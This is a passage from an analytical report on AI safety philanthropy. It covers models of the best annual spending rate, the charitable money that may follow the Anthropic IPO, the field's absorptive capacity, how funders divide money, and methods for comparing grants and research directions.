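The weight γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes, and if it is strongly negative, whichever is scarcer limits the result. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they think that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing developers.

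The probability of success then follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. Unlike in the logarithmic model, each unit of work raises the chance of success by more than the one before until preparedness reaches S₀, and by less after that.

Finally, the model multiplies Q for each year by the probability that AI arrives in that year, reduces the product by 2% for each year of delay to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total, though the search may not find it. Users can add a warning period, in which the funder learns exactly when AI will arrive and spends a fixed share of the remaining money before then.

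### How much to spend each year

The table gives the approximate average share of capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The percentages in the first column are the chances of success if AGI had arrived immediately.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
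| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated from the grants of the two largest funders that the community was then spending at most 3%, so every cell in the table implied an increase. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AI is close and the slowest if it is far away. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with plenty of time can save until it has enough money to get there.

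The benefit of choosing the right spending rate varies widely. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the discounted probability of success by 39% for a medium problem and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median. These are relative gains, so a 39% gain would turn a 20% chance into about 28%. For a medium problem and a 2040 median, the gain is given as 15% in the published table, where it is described as a lower bound, but as around 30% in the discussion.

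Cook later reran the model with random values for nearly all its inputs, to find a spending rate that does well across many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best rates were about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and warned that more were needed. Still, these rates are much lower than the 35% in the table, which depends on being fairly sure that AI is close and the problem is hard.

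In the model, if the funder gets six months' warning and spends 10% of its money in that time, the discounted probability of success is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's warning and 20% of the money spent, the probability is 56% higher. Cook and Corlouer also found, apparently to their surprise, that the possibility of a warning raises the best rate of spending before it comes.

These two gains are the least reliable results, because a reader found that they depend on the unit of money. To represent poorer returns during the warning, the model lowers the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. If spending of $800 million a year is entered in millions, as 800, this cuts the yield from 7.4 to 1.4. If it is entered in billions, as 0.8, the yield rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.99. Cook acknowledged the problem and pointed out that it doesn't affect the main results, which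 assume no warning.

### Saving for a late arrival when an early one is likelier

The S-shaped curve can justify saving for long timelines even when the funder expects short ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90% chance of arriving early. Spending now adds 20 units of preparedness by the early date and 40 by the late one, while saving adds none by the early date and 80 by the late one. If the curve's steepness is 0.1, the better choice depends on the initial level of preparedness.

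| Chance of success with no further work | Overall chance if the funder spends now | Overall chance if the funder saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% |

In the second case, 20 units raise the chance of success on the early date only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The same funder's 80 units raise the chance of success on the late date to 75%, which is worth more even if the funder has only a one-in-ten chance of using them.

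Cook and Corlouer found that such saving is only occasionally right. The discount rate has to be low, and the chance of success has to be very low now but rise steeply as preparedness increases to a level the funder can reach within a few decades. Influence must also either stay affordable or not matter much, since a funder who saves for twenty years will pay far more for it. Cook and Corlouer's example has a median AGI date of 2030 and a 0.1% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately, which is about as pessimistic as the case for working only where success is possible.

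Even with a median timeline of 2050, the best schedule is to spend heavily at once if research can't replace influence and influence is about to become expensive. A funder who thinks a few companies will soon stop being open to outside advice has a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on short timelines.

### Dickens's simpler model

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year. Donors hold a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research. They know neither when AI will arrive nor how much research they need, and they allow for a tenfold error in either estimate. Everyone dies if the donors haven't funded enough research by the time AI arrives; otherwise, they gain a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money.

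If the median arrival date is 2050, the donors should spend nothing while arrival within the decade is very unlikely, and their spending should peak at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years.

Much of the gap between the two models comes from how they value money left unspent when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer treat it as worthless, so their funder might as well spend it beforehand. Dickens tried the same assumption in an earlier draft and found that donors should spend a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions everything at once. He also let donors turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending a large sum in one decade. Cook and Corlouer's funder would lose most of the benefit by doing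 that, and also has to buy influence before its price rises.

A foundation that exists only to make AI safe should care little about leftover money. Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and animal welfare, has other uses for it, though nobody knows what those causes will need after transformative AI. Cook and Corlouer's assumption about the cost of a late rush of spending is far closer to how research works.

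Both models change when people are the scarce resource. Dickens told a reader that if a community had 1% of the labour it needed, could grow its labour by 20% a year through recruitment, and had a median timeline of 2050, it should only recruit until 2050. Cook and Corlouer built an alternative model in which direct work uses up a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself. In this model, the community should put at most about 3% of the stock a year into direct work that soon loses its value if the median is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. Paying to train a researcher spends money but adds to the stock of people, so a funder can follow both versions by spending quickly on growing the community.

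### The value of a better forecast

If the right spending rate depends on the arrival date, knowing more about that date has some value. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to Metaculus's forecast at the time, which had a median of 2039. Suppose a funder moves from near-certainty in the later forecast to near-certainty in the earlier one and changes its spending to match. Judged by its new beliefs, this change in spending raises the discounted probability of success by about 40%. A funder who moves the other way gains about 20%. In Cook's example of a medium-difficulty problem, the figures are 35% and 20%.

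These numbers make the ranking of the two mistakes look clearer than it is. In his discussion of the results, Cook writes that when the problem is hard, the largest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines. This is plausible because a funder that has already spent its money can't get it back if AI turns out to be late, and early spending on a hard problem may have bought very little.

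A funder gains almost nothing by adjusting its spending when it shifts less than ten percentage points of confidence from one forecast to the other, or even when it moves from 40% to 60%. Most of the revisions that forecasters made in 2026 were therefore too small to justify a new budget. A funder that had planned for 2040 could have reason to change its budget if it now accepts the November forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #194*, thought many people had changed their views too much that month, and advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

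### One funder or thousands

Both models give the best spending rate for the whole field. As with the split between timelines, this is a poor guide for a donor who controls only part of the money. Suppose the field has $10 billion and spends 3% of it a year, while the best rate is 10%. A donor with $100 million who copied the best rate would give away $10 million in the first year. But the field is spending $700 million a year too little, so the donor would do better to give everything at once, which would still raise the year's total only from $300 million to about $400 million. However, a larger funder might respond by holding back $100 million of its own, leaving the amount of research unchanged.

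One reader, who had studied the timing of donations as a game between funders, told Cook that his assumption of a single funder partly explained why they had reached different conclusions. Such games quickly become too hard to solve as they include more realistic detail. Cook replied that a single funder was a fair approximation for AI safety, because its donors share a goal. That argument was more convincing in 2022 than it is now, because thousands of staff at AI companies are about to become donors.

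Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out research that universities or companies would do without the funder's money, which they consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The omission does no harm if there is little such research, and the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal, so the difficult cases are those in between. The main model also leaves out AI systems that speed up safety research, although users can simulate this speedup by raising the returns during the warning period.

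The model's roughly forty inputs are guesses from 2022. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no more. He derived one input, the growth rate of the effective altruism movement's wealth, from an estimate that the movement had $32.3 billion. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks, in November 2022. More than half of the money that Cook had modeled as growing by 20% a year disappeared. A funder who keeps its capital in one volatile asset takes the same risk, which the simple argument from compound interest leaves out.

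A more recent model also favours early effort, though it concerns an AI company's computing power instead of a donor's money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides computing power among research on new capabilities, safety research and customers during takeoff. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage, so the company shifts computing power from customers to safety mostly near the start. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Idle computing power earns no interest, so a company has less reason than a foundation to wait.

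### The money that may be coming

By late 2026 the field stood to receive far more money than the models assumed. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a possible $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. One of them, Anthropic's, took place on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company and its staff have promised to charity in general.

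| Source | Approximate value | When it could be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion at $95 a share | Sales restricted for up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| The seven founders' pledges | $112 billion at the $83 listing price | Sales restricted for up to a year |

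Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. All the values depend on the share price, and a fall from about $95 to $87.64 within three trading days took $12 billion off the first three rows combined. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction but no deadline for passing the money on. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, the Associated Press reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

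If the money does come, it strengthens the case for spending existing funds now. Suppose the field's annual spending rises from $1 billion in 2026 to $3 billion in 2028, and returns diminish as they do for research in Cook and Corlouer's model. The last dollar in 2028 then buys only 46% as much as the last dollar in 2026. Two years of interest at 8.5% would raise this to 55%, so a donor who waited would lose almost half the benefit. For the same reason, *we need unhobbled donors* urges small donors to start new projects that larger funders can later expand.

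Anyone who counts on the money takes a risk, as the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange showed. The head of one charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too much on one funder. Funders already in the field may be at risk too. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher if anything. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a fair point about urgent work, but a stall would also make long timelines more likely, and slow projects such as doctoral programmes would lose their funding just when they had become more valuable. A funder who wants to protect them could sell some AI shares now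 and set the proceeds aside.

### When money outruns people

The first three sources are now worth about $144 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the rates in Cook and Corlouer's table would imply spending between $0.7 billion and $5 billion a year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The field may not be able to absorb several times that much.

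Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field employs 100 competent researchers at $300,000 each, and that 20 more will be ready to join next year. Its funders double the annual budget from $30 million to $60 million. Hiring the 20 new researchers uses only $6 million of the increase. The other $24 million goes to higher pay for the same people, or to projects whose staff can't yet do the work. If the funders instead invested that $24 million at 8.5%, they would have $26 million a year later, when there might be more people to hire.

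Funders can spend more on some things despite the shortage of people. Researchers can use more computing power without hiring anyone, and higher pay may draw people away from AI companies. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both, but it still says that it is short of staff and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

New organisations can raise the amount the field can usefully spend. A capable graduate can't start if every experienced researcher already has too many people to supervise. If $10 million of the $24 million created an organisation that could train 30 people a year from 2029, the field could usefully spend another $9 million on salaries after the first year's intake, and more after each later one. The grant would look like a waste if judged by the research it produced in 2027, and it would come too late if AI research became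 fully automated before 2029. The benefit would be smaller if the founders came from existing safety teams, because those teams would lose some of their own capacity.

Coefficient Giving has begun to spend heavily in this way. It approved $160 million for Resolution, the nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that pursues neglected research directions. It also approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, twelve days after the first conversation with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for founders, and it thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Large grants like these commit money quickly but don't require the organisation to spend it quickly. The founder can hire people who need job security, and the organisation can grow as fast as it finds them.

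### Closing the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants for AI safety since 2017, had to decide how quickly to spend its last few million dollars when it closed in August 2026. Its managers were stepping back partly because other funders had entered the field and partly because other work seemed more valuable to them. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) reports that about $2.8 million, or three-quarters of the balance, will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through a new platform where several funders share evaluations and costs. The remaining $0.9 million or so is a starting grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which supports early-stage projects to reduce risks from powerful AI.

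The managers wanted the donations to have as much expected impact as possible within the purpose for which people had given them. They judged that they could spend the balance without lowering their standards much. This is plausible, because $3.7 million is less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A fund that small can spend everything at once and barely reduce the returns to further spending in the field. Seeding the successor is a small investment in absorptive capacity, because the new fund can make grants and build a record immediately instead of having to raise money first.

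The announcement also argues that the field is shorter of people who can notice overlooked ideas that matter and act on them quickly than of hours for evaluating grants, even with billions of dollars on the way. This contradicts a common view of what limits fast spending. Such judgement tends to come from years of running organisations or doing research, and full-time grantmakers have little time for either. Coefficient Giving's experience partly supports the common view. Its technical safety team tripled in size within about a year, its grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million, and one of its staff estimated that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. More evaluators can clear a backlog of good proposals, but this doesn't address a shortage of ideas for new organisations.

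## How funders divide money now, and how directions can be compared

A grantmaker who wants to add something useful has to know what others already fund. Nobody keeps complete accounts for the field, but partial counts suggest that one grantmaker provides most of the philanthropic money and that most technical researchers work on methods for current models.

### Where the money comes from

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) is a digest for people who want to apply for grants, donate or become grantmakers. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information. The table covers nine of the bulletin's eleven funders, leaving out two small funds, and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

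| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. The 2026 share is less certain because the estimate for Longview doubles the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The figures also count some money twice, because these funders sometimes give to each other. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is $351 million, for a somewhat different set of grants. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

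Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 at $9 billion to $15 billion, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024. This range is hard to reconcile with the bulletin's total of about $540 million for 2025, because Coefficient Giving doubled its spending between those years. If AI safety funding reaches $1.8 billion in 2026, the 2023 climate figure will be only five to eight times as large.

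Spending by companies and governments is harder to measure. According to Arb Research, among five large AI companies in 2025, the one with the largest share of its staff on safety teams had less than 5%, and the one with the smallest had less than 1%. Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but that figure leaves out most of its computing costs and doesn't separate safety from other work. Arb Research also names the UK's AI Security Institute, its Canadian counterpart and the British research agency ARIA as funders of particular directions, but gives no amounts.

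### Where the researchers work

In its 2025 review, Arb Research listed recent papers and posts from about 70 lines of technical research and estimated the full-time staff in most of them. These are some of the larger and smaller lines of research.

| Line of research | Full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models during training | More than 500 | 18 |
| Interpretability: reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
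| Capability evaluations | More than 100 | 34 |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | More than 100 | 57 |
| Filters and monitors around a model | More than 100 | 6 |
| Interpretability: sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Limiting the harm from misaligned models | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weaker models supervising stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Theory: how minds form shared concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Theory: mathematics of learning agents | 3 | 6 |

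Someone who works on two lines is counted in both, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. The columns also show that paper counts are a poor measure of effort. More than 100 people work on filters and monitors, mostly inside companies that have little reason to publish. The review lists six papers on this work, fewer than it lists for a group of at most ten theorists.

Very few people work on theory. Arb Research's highest estimates for theoretical work add up to about 73 people, including some counted twice, though it has no estimate for one of the main branches. By comparison, 50 to 100 people were still working on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, in the year that DeepMind's team gave it a lower priority.

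The review leaves out policy, misuse, data centre security and anything private. It mostly covers problems that researchers already know how to write papers about. An early version also listed three of one group's papers under titles that didn't exist, which Arb Research corrected after the group pointed them out.

The other main survey is a landscape report that Dickens, who also built one of the spending models described earlier, wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It covers 34 areas and 77 organisations. Dickens was supposed to review the whole field, but in three months he examined only political advocacy about extinction risk and work to make AI go well for animals. His list of organisations therefore can't be used to fill the gaps in Arb Research's count.

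None of these sources measures how effort divides between short, medium and long timelines. Arb Research sorts many directions by the assumed difficulty of alignment, not by timeline. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams hedge across timelines, but it doesn't publish the split. According to the summary of Dickens's report, much current work is most useful if AI is more than fifteen years away, whereas Ord suspects that the field leans strongly towards short timelines. The staff estimates fit Ord's view better, because most of the people counted work on methods that companies can use within months or a few years. But this is weak evidence, since someone who improves safety training today may be preparing for transformative AI in 2035.

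### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The most common way to compare directions is to split the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good per dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more work) × (% more work per dollar)

Research directions can be compared by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. When these three factors are multiplied, their units cancel to give the good done per dollar. In an invented comparison, interpretability currently receives $100 million a year and theory receives $5 million.

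| | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a complete solution would remove | 5 points | 4 points |
| Share of the problem that 1% more work solves | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Extra work that $100,000 buys | 0.1% | 2% |
| Risk that $100,000 removes | 0.0005 points | 0.0016 points |

Theory scores about three times higher than interpretability, entirely because it is neglected. But neglectedness depends on the total funding each direction will have received by the deadline, not on current spending. If interpretability will have received $1 billion by then and theory $400 million, theory's advantage in neglectedness falls from 20 times to 2.5 times, and interpretability scores higher. A funder therefore needs a timeline to estimate neglectedness.

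Some funders simplify the method by scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and adding the scores, which can put the options in the wrong order. A direction that scores 5, 5 and 1 beats one that scores 3, 3 and 3 by 11 to 9 when the scores are added, but loses by 25 to 27 when they are multiplied. Adding can therefore give a high rank to an important, neglected problem that nobody can make progress on, even though funding it is a bad use of money.

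The method works best for screening broad options. Forethought's *Supplement* uses it to compare helping humanity survive with improving the future if it survives, and finds that the two have comparable priority. Dickens applies a version of it to AI's effects on animals. He supposes that even an AI that follows human values has a 20% chance of being bad for animals, and notes that work on this problem receives far less than 20% as much money as the rest of AI safety. If returns fall in proportion to spending, the next dollar would do more good on the animal problem. He treats the two problems as equally tractable, though tractability is the factor he has least evidence about.

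### The cost of reducing risk

A more direct method is to estimate a project's cost per percentage point of risk removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million programme has a 20% chance of producing a useful safety method, companies have a 30% chance of adopting that method, and adoption would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The programme then removes 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006 points on average, at a cost of about $1.7 billion per point.

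Critics call such figures spurious, and on their own they nearly are. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true cost could be from about $60 million to $45 billion a point. That range is too wide to justify rejecting a project because its estimated cost is $1.7 billion a point and the limit is $1.5 billion.

Comparisons between projects are more reliable than the figures that go into them. If two projects' methods are equally likely to be adopted by companies and would reduce risk equally, those uncertain numbers cancel. The comparison then depends only on relative cost and chance of technical success, which researchers can debate sensibly. Writing out the steps also shows which one is most worth improving. In the example, raising the chance of adoption from 30% to 60% would do as much good as doubling the chance of a discovery, and might be far cheaper.

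Funders seldom publish estimates of this kind for AI safety. Coefficient Giving instead tells outside donors that it can usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, its main source of money. It was recruiting donors when it made this claim and doesn't show the calculation, but its reasons are credible. Good Ventures declines some strong projects, and many groups want most of their income to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from a new donor can lead Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar.

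### Forecasting what a grant will change

Forecasters can also estimate a project's chance of reaching a specific goal with and without a grant. The difference is the grant's estimated effect. Suppose $300,000 would raise one project's chance of success from 60% to 62% and another's from 10% to 16%. The grant would raise the second project's chance by three times as many percentage points, even though that project would probably still fail.

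FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made such forecasts in 2026 for many AI safety projects at several levels of funding. Its notes show how much work it takes to establish what would happen without the grant. Timaeus, a small interpretability group, had already merged into the well-funded nonprofit Resolution. An independent theorist seeking funding already had enough money to continue through 2026. In both cases, a funder who assumed the work would stop without a grant would have overestimated the grant's effect.

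The forecasters needed definitions of success that were strict enough to check. Forethought succeeds if, by December 2028, two official documents from governments or leading AI companies cite its new work as a basis for action. ControlAI, an advocacy group, succeeds if it reaches 250 signatures from lawmakers, starting from about 120 to 130. Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI behaviour, succeeds if two organisations publicly name those tools in an official evaluation. FutureSearch notes that companies already use such tools privately but rarely credit the makers.

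Definitions like these favour work whose results outsiders can easily see. They also favour work suited to short timelines, because a doctoral programme whose graduates start useful research in 2031 would score zero in 2028 however good it was. A funder can reduce this second bias by forecasting intermediate results, such as how many students will have an experienced supervisor by 2028. The bias towards visible results is harder to remove, so it may be better to use forecasts only to compare projects of the same kind, such as one theory project with another.

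### Looking back at old grants

Retrospective reviews judge research directions by their results rather than by predictions. Coefficient Giving's 2025 article lists several successes, including Cybench, a test of hacking ability that it paid for and that evaluators now run on new models before release. MATS, a training programme it supports, reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it had to catch up in 2025.

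A list of successes leaves out the grants that failed, and many MATS participants might have found safety jobs without the programme. A fairer review would pick past grants at random, ask people with no stake in them what changed, and divide the results by the cost of the whole sample. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, which is enough for a useful sample.

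Independent reviewers are scarce. Giving What We Can assesses grantmakers on behalf of donors. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight grantmakers that work on catastrophic risks, but only one was ready for review, and that one works on nuclear weapons. Giving What We Can will hold some donations until it can complete more reviews in early 2027. Waiting a few months is reasonable for a fund that promises its donors evidence, but the delay is a serious drawback for anyone who expects transformative AI within two years.

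### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

The methods described so far produce one person's ranking, but a funder often has several advisers who disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a formal method for combining advisers' views, described in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* (2021). Each adviser, called a recommender, states how the value of an extra dollar to each applicant falls as the grant grows. Each funder makes similar statements about the value of deferring to each recommender. They discuss and revise these numbers and simulate the results before the funders decide.

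In this simplified example, two recommenders, Asha and Ben, consider three grants. The entries are the values they assign to the first, second and third $100,000.

| | Tests | Theory | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 9, 6, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Ben | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 5, 3 |

The funder lets each of them direct $200,000, and they take turns placing $100,000 where they think it will do the most good. Asha gives first to the tests, and Ben to theory. On her second turn, Asha values another $100,000 for the tests at 6 and the first $100,000 for the training programme at 5, so she gives to the tests again. Ben values more theory at 7 and the training programme at 6, so he gives to theory again. The tests and theory end up with $200,000 each, and the training programme gets nothing.

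If each had another $100,000, Asha would fund the training programme, which she values at 5, compared with 3 for the tests. Ben would then see that the programme already had its first $100,000. He values the next $100,000 there at 5, more than the 4 he assigns to theory, so he would fund the programme too, and all three grants would reach $200,000. The outcome also depends on how much the funder trusts each person. If Asha directed $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the tests would get $200,000 and the others $100,000 each.

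Averaging the two sets of numbers would instead give the training programme $200,000 of the $400,000 and the others $100,000 each, because both recommenders quite like the programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that its procedure in the 2021 round, which had six recommenders and three funders, favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that all the recommenders agreed on. This helps unusual research, which a committee would often reject.

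The procedure also makes bad projects more likely to be funded. If each of six people has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a worthless project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of them will is 47%. The damage is limited because a mistaken recommender can spend only their own share, and discussion gives the others a chance to object. The procedure therefore suits a funder who worries more about missing good ideas than about paying for bad ones.

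### Judging the whole portfolio

A funder who estimates the value of each grant separately can choose a bad set of grants, even if the estimates are careful. Suppose two teams each want to build a test for the same dangerous ability. Either test alone is worth 6, but both together are worth only 7 because they would mostly find the same things. A theory project is worth 4. If the funder can afford two grants and ranks them separately, it will choose both tests and get 7, when one test and the theory project would have been worth 10. The recommenders' estimates in the previous example have the same weakness, since they show how each grant's value falls as that grant grows, but not how it falls when a rival project gets money.

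Gaps are even harder to see from a pile of applications, because nobody applies to do the missing work. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them. Its examples include policy work in important but neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. Coefficient Giving's staff could notice this only by comparing a list of what the field needs with what exists. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that the staff have turned to filling such gaps as their timelines have shortened. Finding a founder takes much more staff time per dollar than judging an application, so they had to close an open call for proposals.

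A funder who judges each application separately could also approve ten good projects without noticing that they all depend on future AI resembling today's language models.

A funder can start with the existing portfolio, including other people's grants, and estimate what it would lose without each project and gain from each candidate. This is more practical than comparing every possible portfolio, since twenty applications allow more than a million combinations. The funder can repeat the exercise assuming advanced AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045. The estimates will be rough, but a funder doesn't need precise numbers to notice duplicated tests or missing founders.

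### When a few funders shape the field

If one grantmaker provides more than half the money, the field ends up neglecting whatever that grantmaker overlooks, because researchers learn what it likes and propose that. Coefficient Giving accepts this point, and says it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was backing technical safety work before Coefficient Giving caught up.

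The growing number of funders will add less independent judgement than it seems to, because several organisations can pass on the views of the same few people. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, are among the first backers of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving also advises more than twenty other large donors, and it paid for Arb Research's review of the field. The OpenAI Foundation is a more independent source of money, but it is tied to the industry that safety research is supposed to scrutinise.

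Large funders could give part of their budget to individuals who choose grants without needing approval. Manifund does this on a small scale, and made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving made a similar number of grants, worth $400 million. Moving even 2% of that to independent grantmakers would give them $8 million, more than Manifund distributed in total, and the large funder would lose little if those grantmakers chose badly.

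### The Transformative AI Fund's bet

The charity EA Funds was unusually clear about its assumptions when it launched the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. It expects a great deal of money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who writes about philanthropy, that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable spending. Ransohoff also thinks the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough organisations exist in time.

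The fund therefore makes small, early grants, usually below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. EA Funds argues that whether a pilot happens often depends on getting a first $25,000, and that many people would start something if they didn't have to spend months raising money first. The fund takes applications from anyone, because it expects many of its best grants to be for ideas it wouldn't have thought of. This complements Coefficient Giving's search for founders to fill gaps it has already identified.

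EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed enough to justify the rest, which makes the fund hard to assess. If it spends its $1 million starting grant on 13 projects of about $75,000, and each has a 5% chance of becoming a great success, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. A fund twice as good at choosing projects would have a 75% chance, and one half as good would have a 28% chance. Whether the fund has a great success in its first year is therefore only weak evidence of how well it chooses. The quarterly reports that EA Funds has promised can show sooner whether it responds quickly and whether its projects would have found funding elsewhere.

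Stating the bet lets donors compare it with their own beliefs. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page advises people who doubt that AI will be transformative to give elsewhere, and the launch announcement says the same to anyone who rejects the argument that a wave of money is coming. The bet also depends on an unstated view about timelines. The announcement lists a PhD among the safer options that applicants may choose if money comes too slowly. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 might not consider it a loss if an applicant chose a good doctoral programme instead.

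### Research or advocacy for the next dollar

Dickens thinks the next dollar should go to political advocacy, such as briefing lawmakers and drafting bills, and his argument is a good test of the methods. Safety research reduces risk only if companies or governments act on it, and he believes few people are working to make them do so. According to his report's summary, advocacy receives less than 10% as much money as technical and policy research. If the two were equally important and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, the next dollar would do more than ten times as much good in advocacy as in research.

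The 10% figure comes from quick estimates, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure the amounts. The best count he cites, based on LinkedIn profiles, shows three times as many governance researchers as advocates. Neglectedness also means something different when there are opponents. AI companies also spend money on policy, which Dickens thinks is mostly to resist safety rules. Suppose advocates spend x, their opponents spend y, and the chance of winning is x / (x + y). The next dollar advocates spend then adds y / (x + y)² to that chance. If opponents spend $100 million, advocates with $5 million get about twice as much from the next dollar as they would with $50 million, compared with ten times as much under the logarithmic model.

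An estimate of the cost of reducing risk has to include the chance that advocacy does harm. Dickens acknowledges that talk of AI's importance has encouraged people to build it, and that some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default. He is more optimistic, partly because he found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. Suppose a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of an effective law by 1 percentage point if it went well and lower it by 2 if it backfired, and that the law would cut the risk by 3 points. With no chance of backfiring, the campaign would remove 0.03 points of risk on average, five times as much as the research programme in the earlier example. With a 20% chance of backfiring it would remove 0.012 points, and with a 27% chance it would remove about as much as the research programme. If the chance of backfiring is above one in three, the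 campaign does harm on average.

Forecasts don't settle the dispute because they predict outcomes that can't be compared directly, such as a lawmaker's signature and a company's citation of a research paper. There is also little historical evidence on either side. Dickens is encouraged by SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it, but the bill's failure could equally show that opponents can stop such a bill at the last step.

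He also argues that research works best on long timelines, since people would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing a field of AI policy before campaigning for its conclusions. But laws can also be slow. Dickens notes that the rules in SB 53, a later Californian law, will not fully apply until 2030. Technical work that a company can adopt in six months may take effect sooner.

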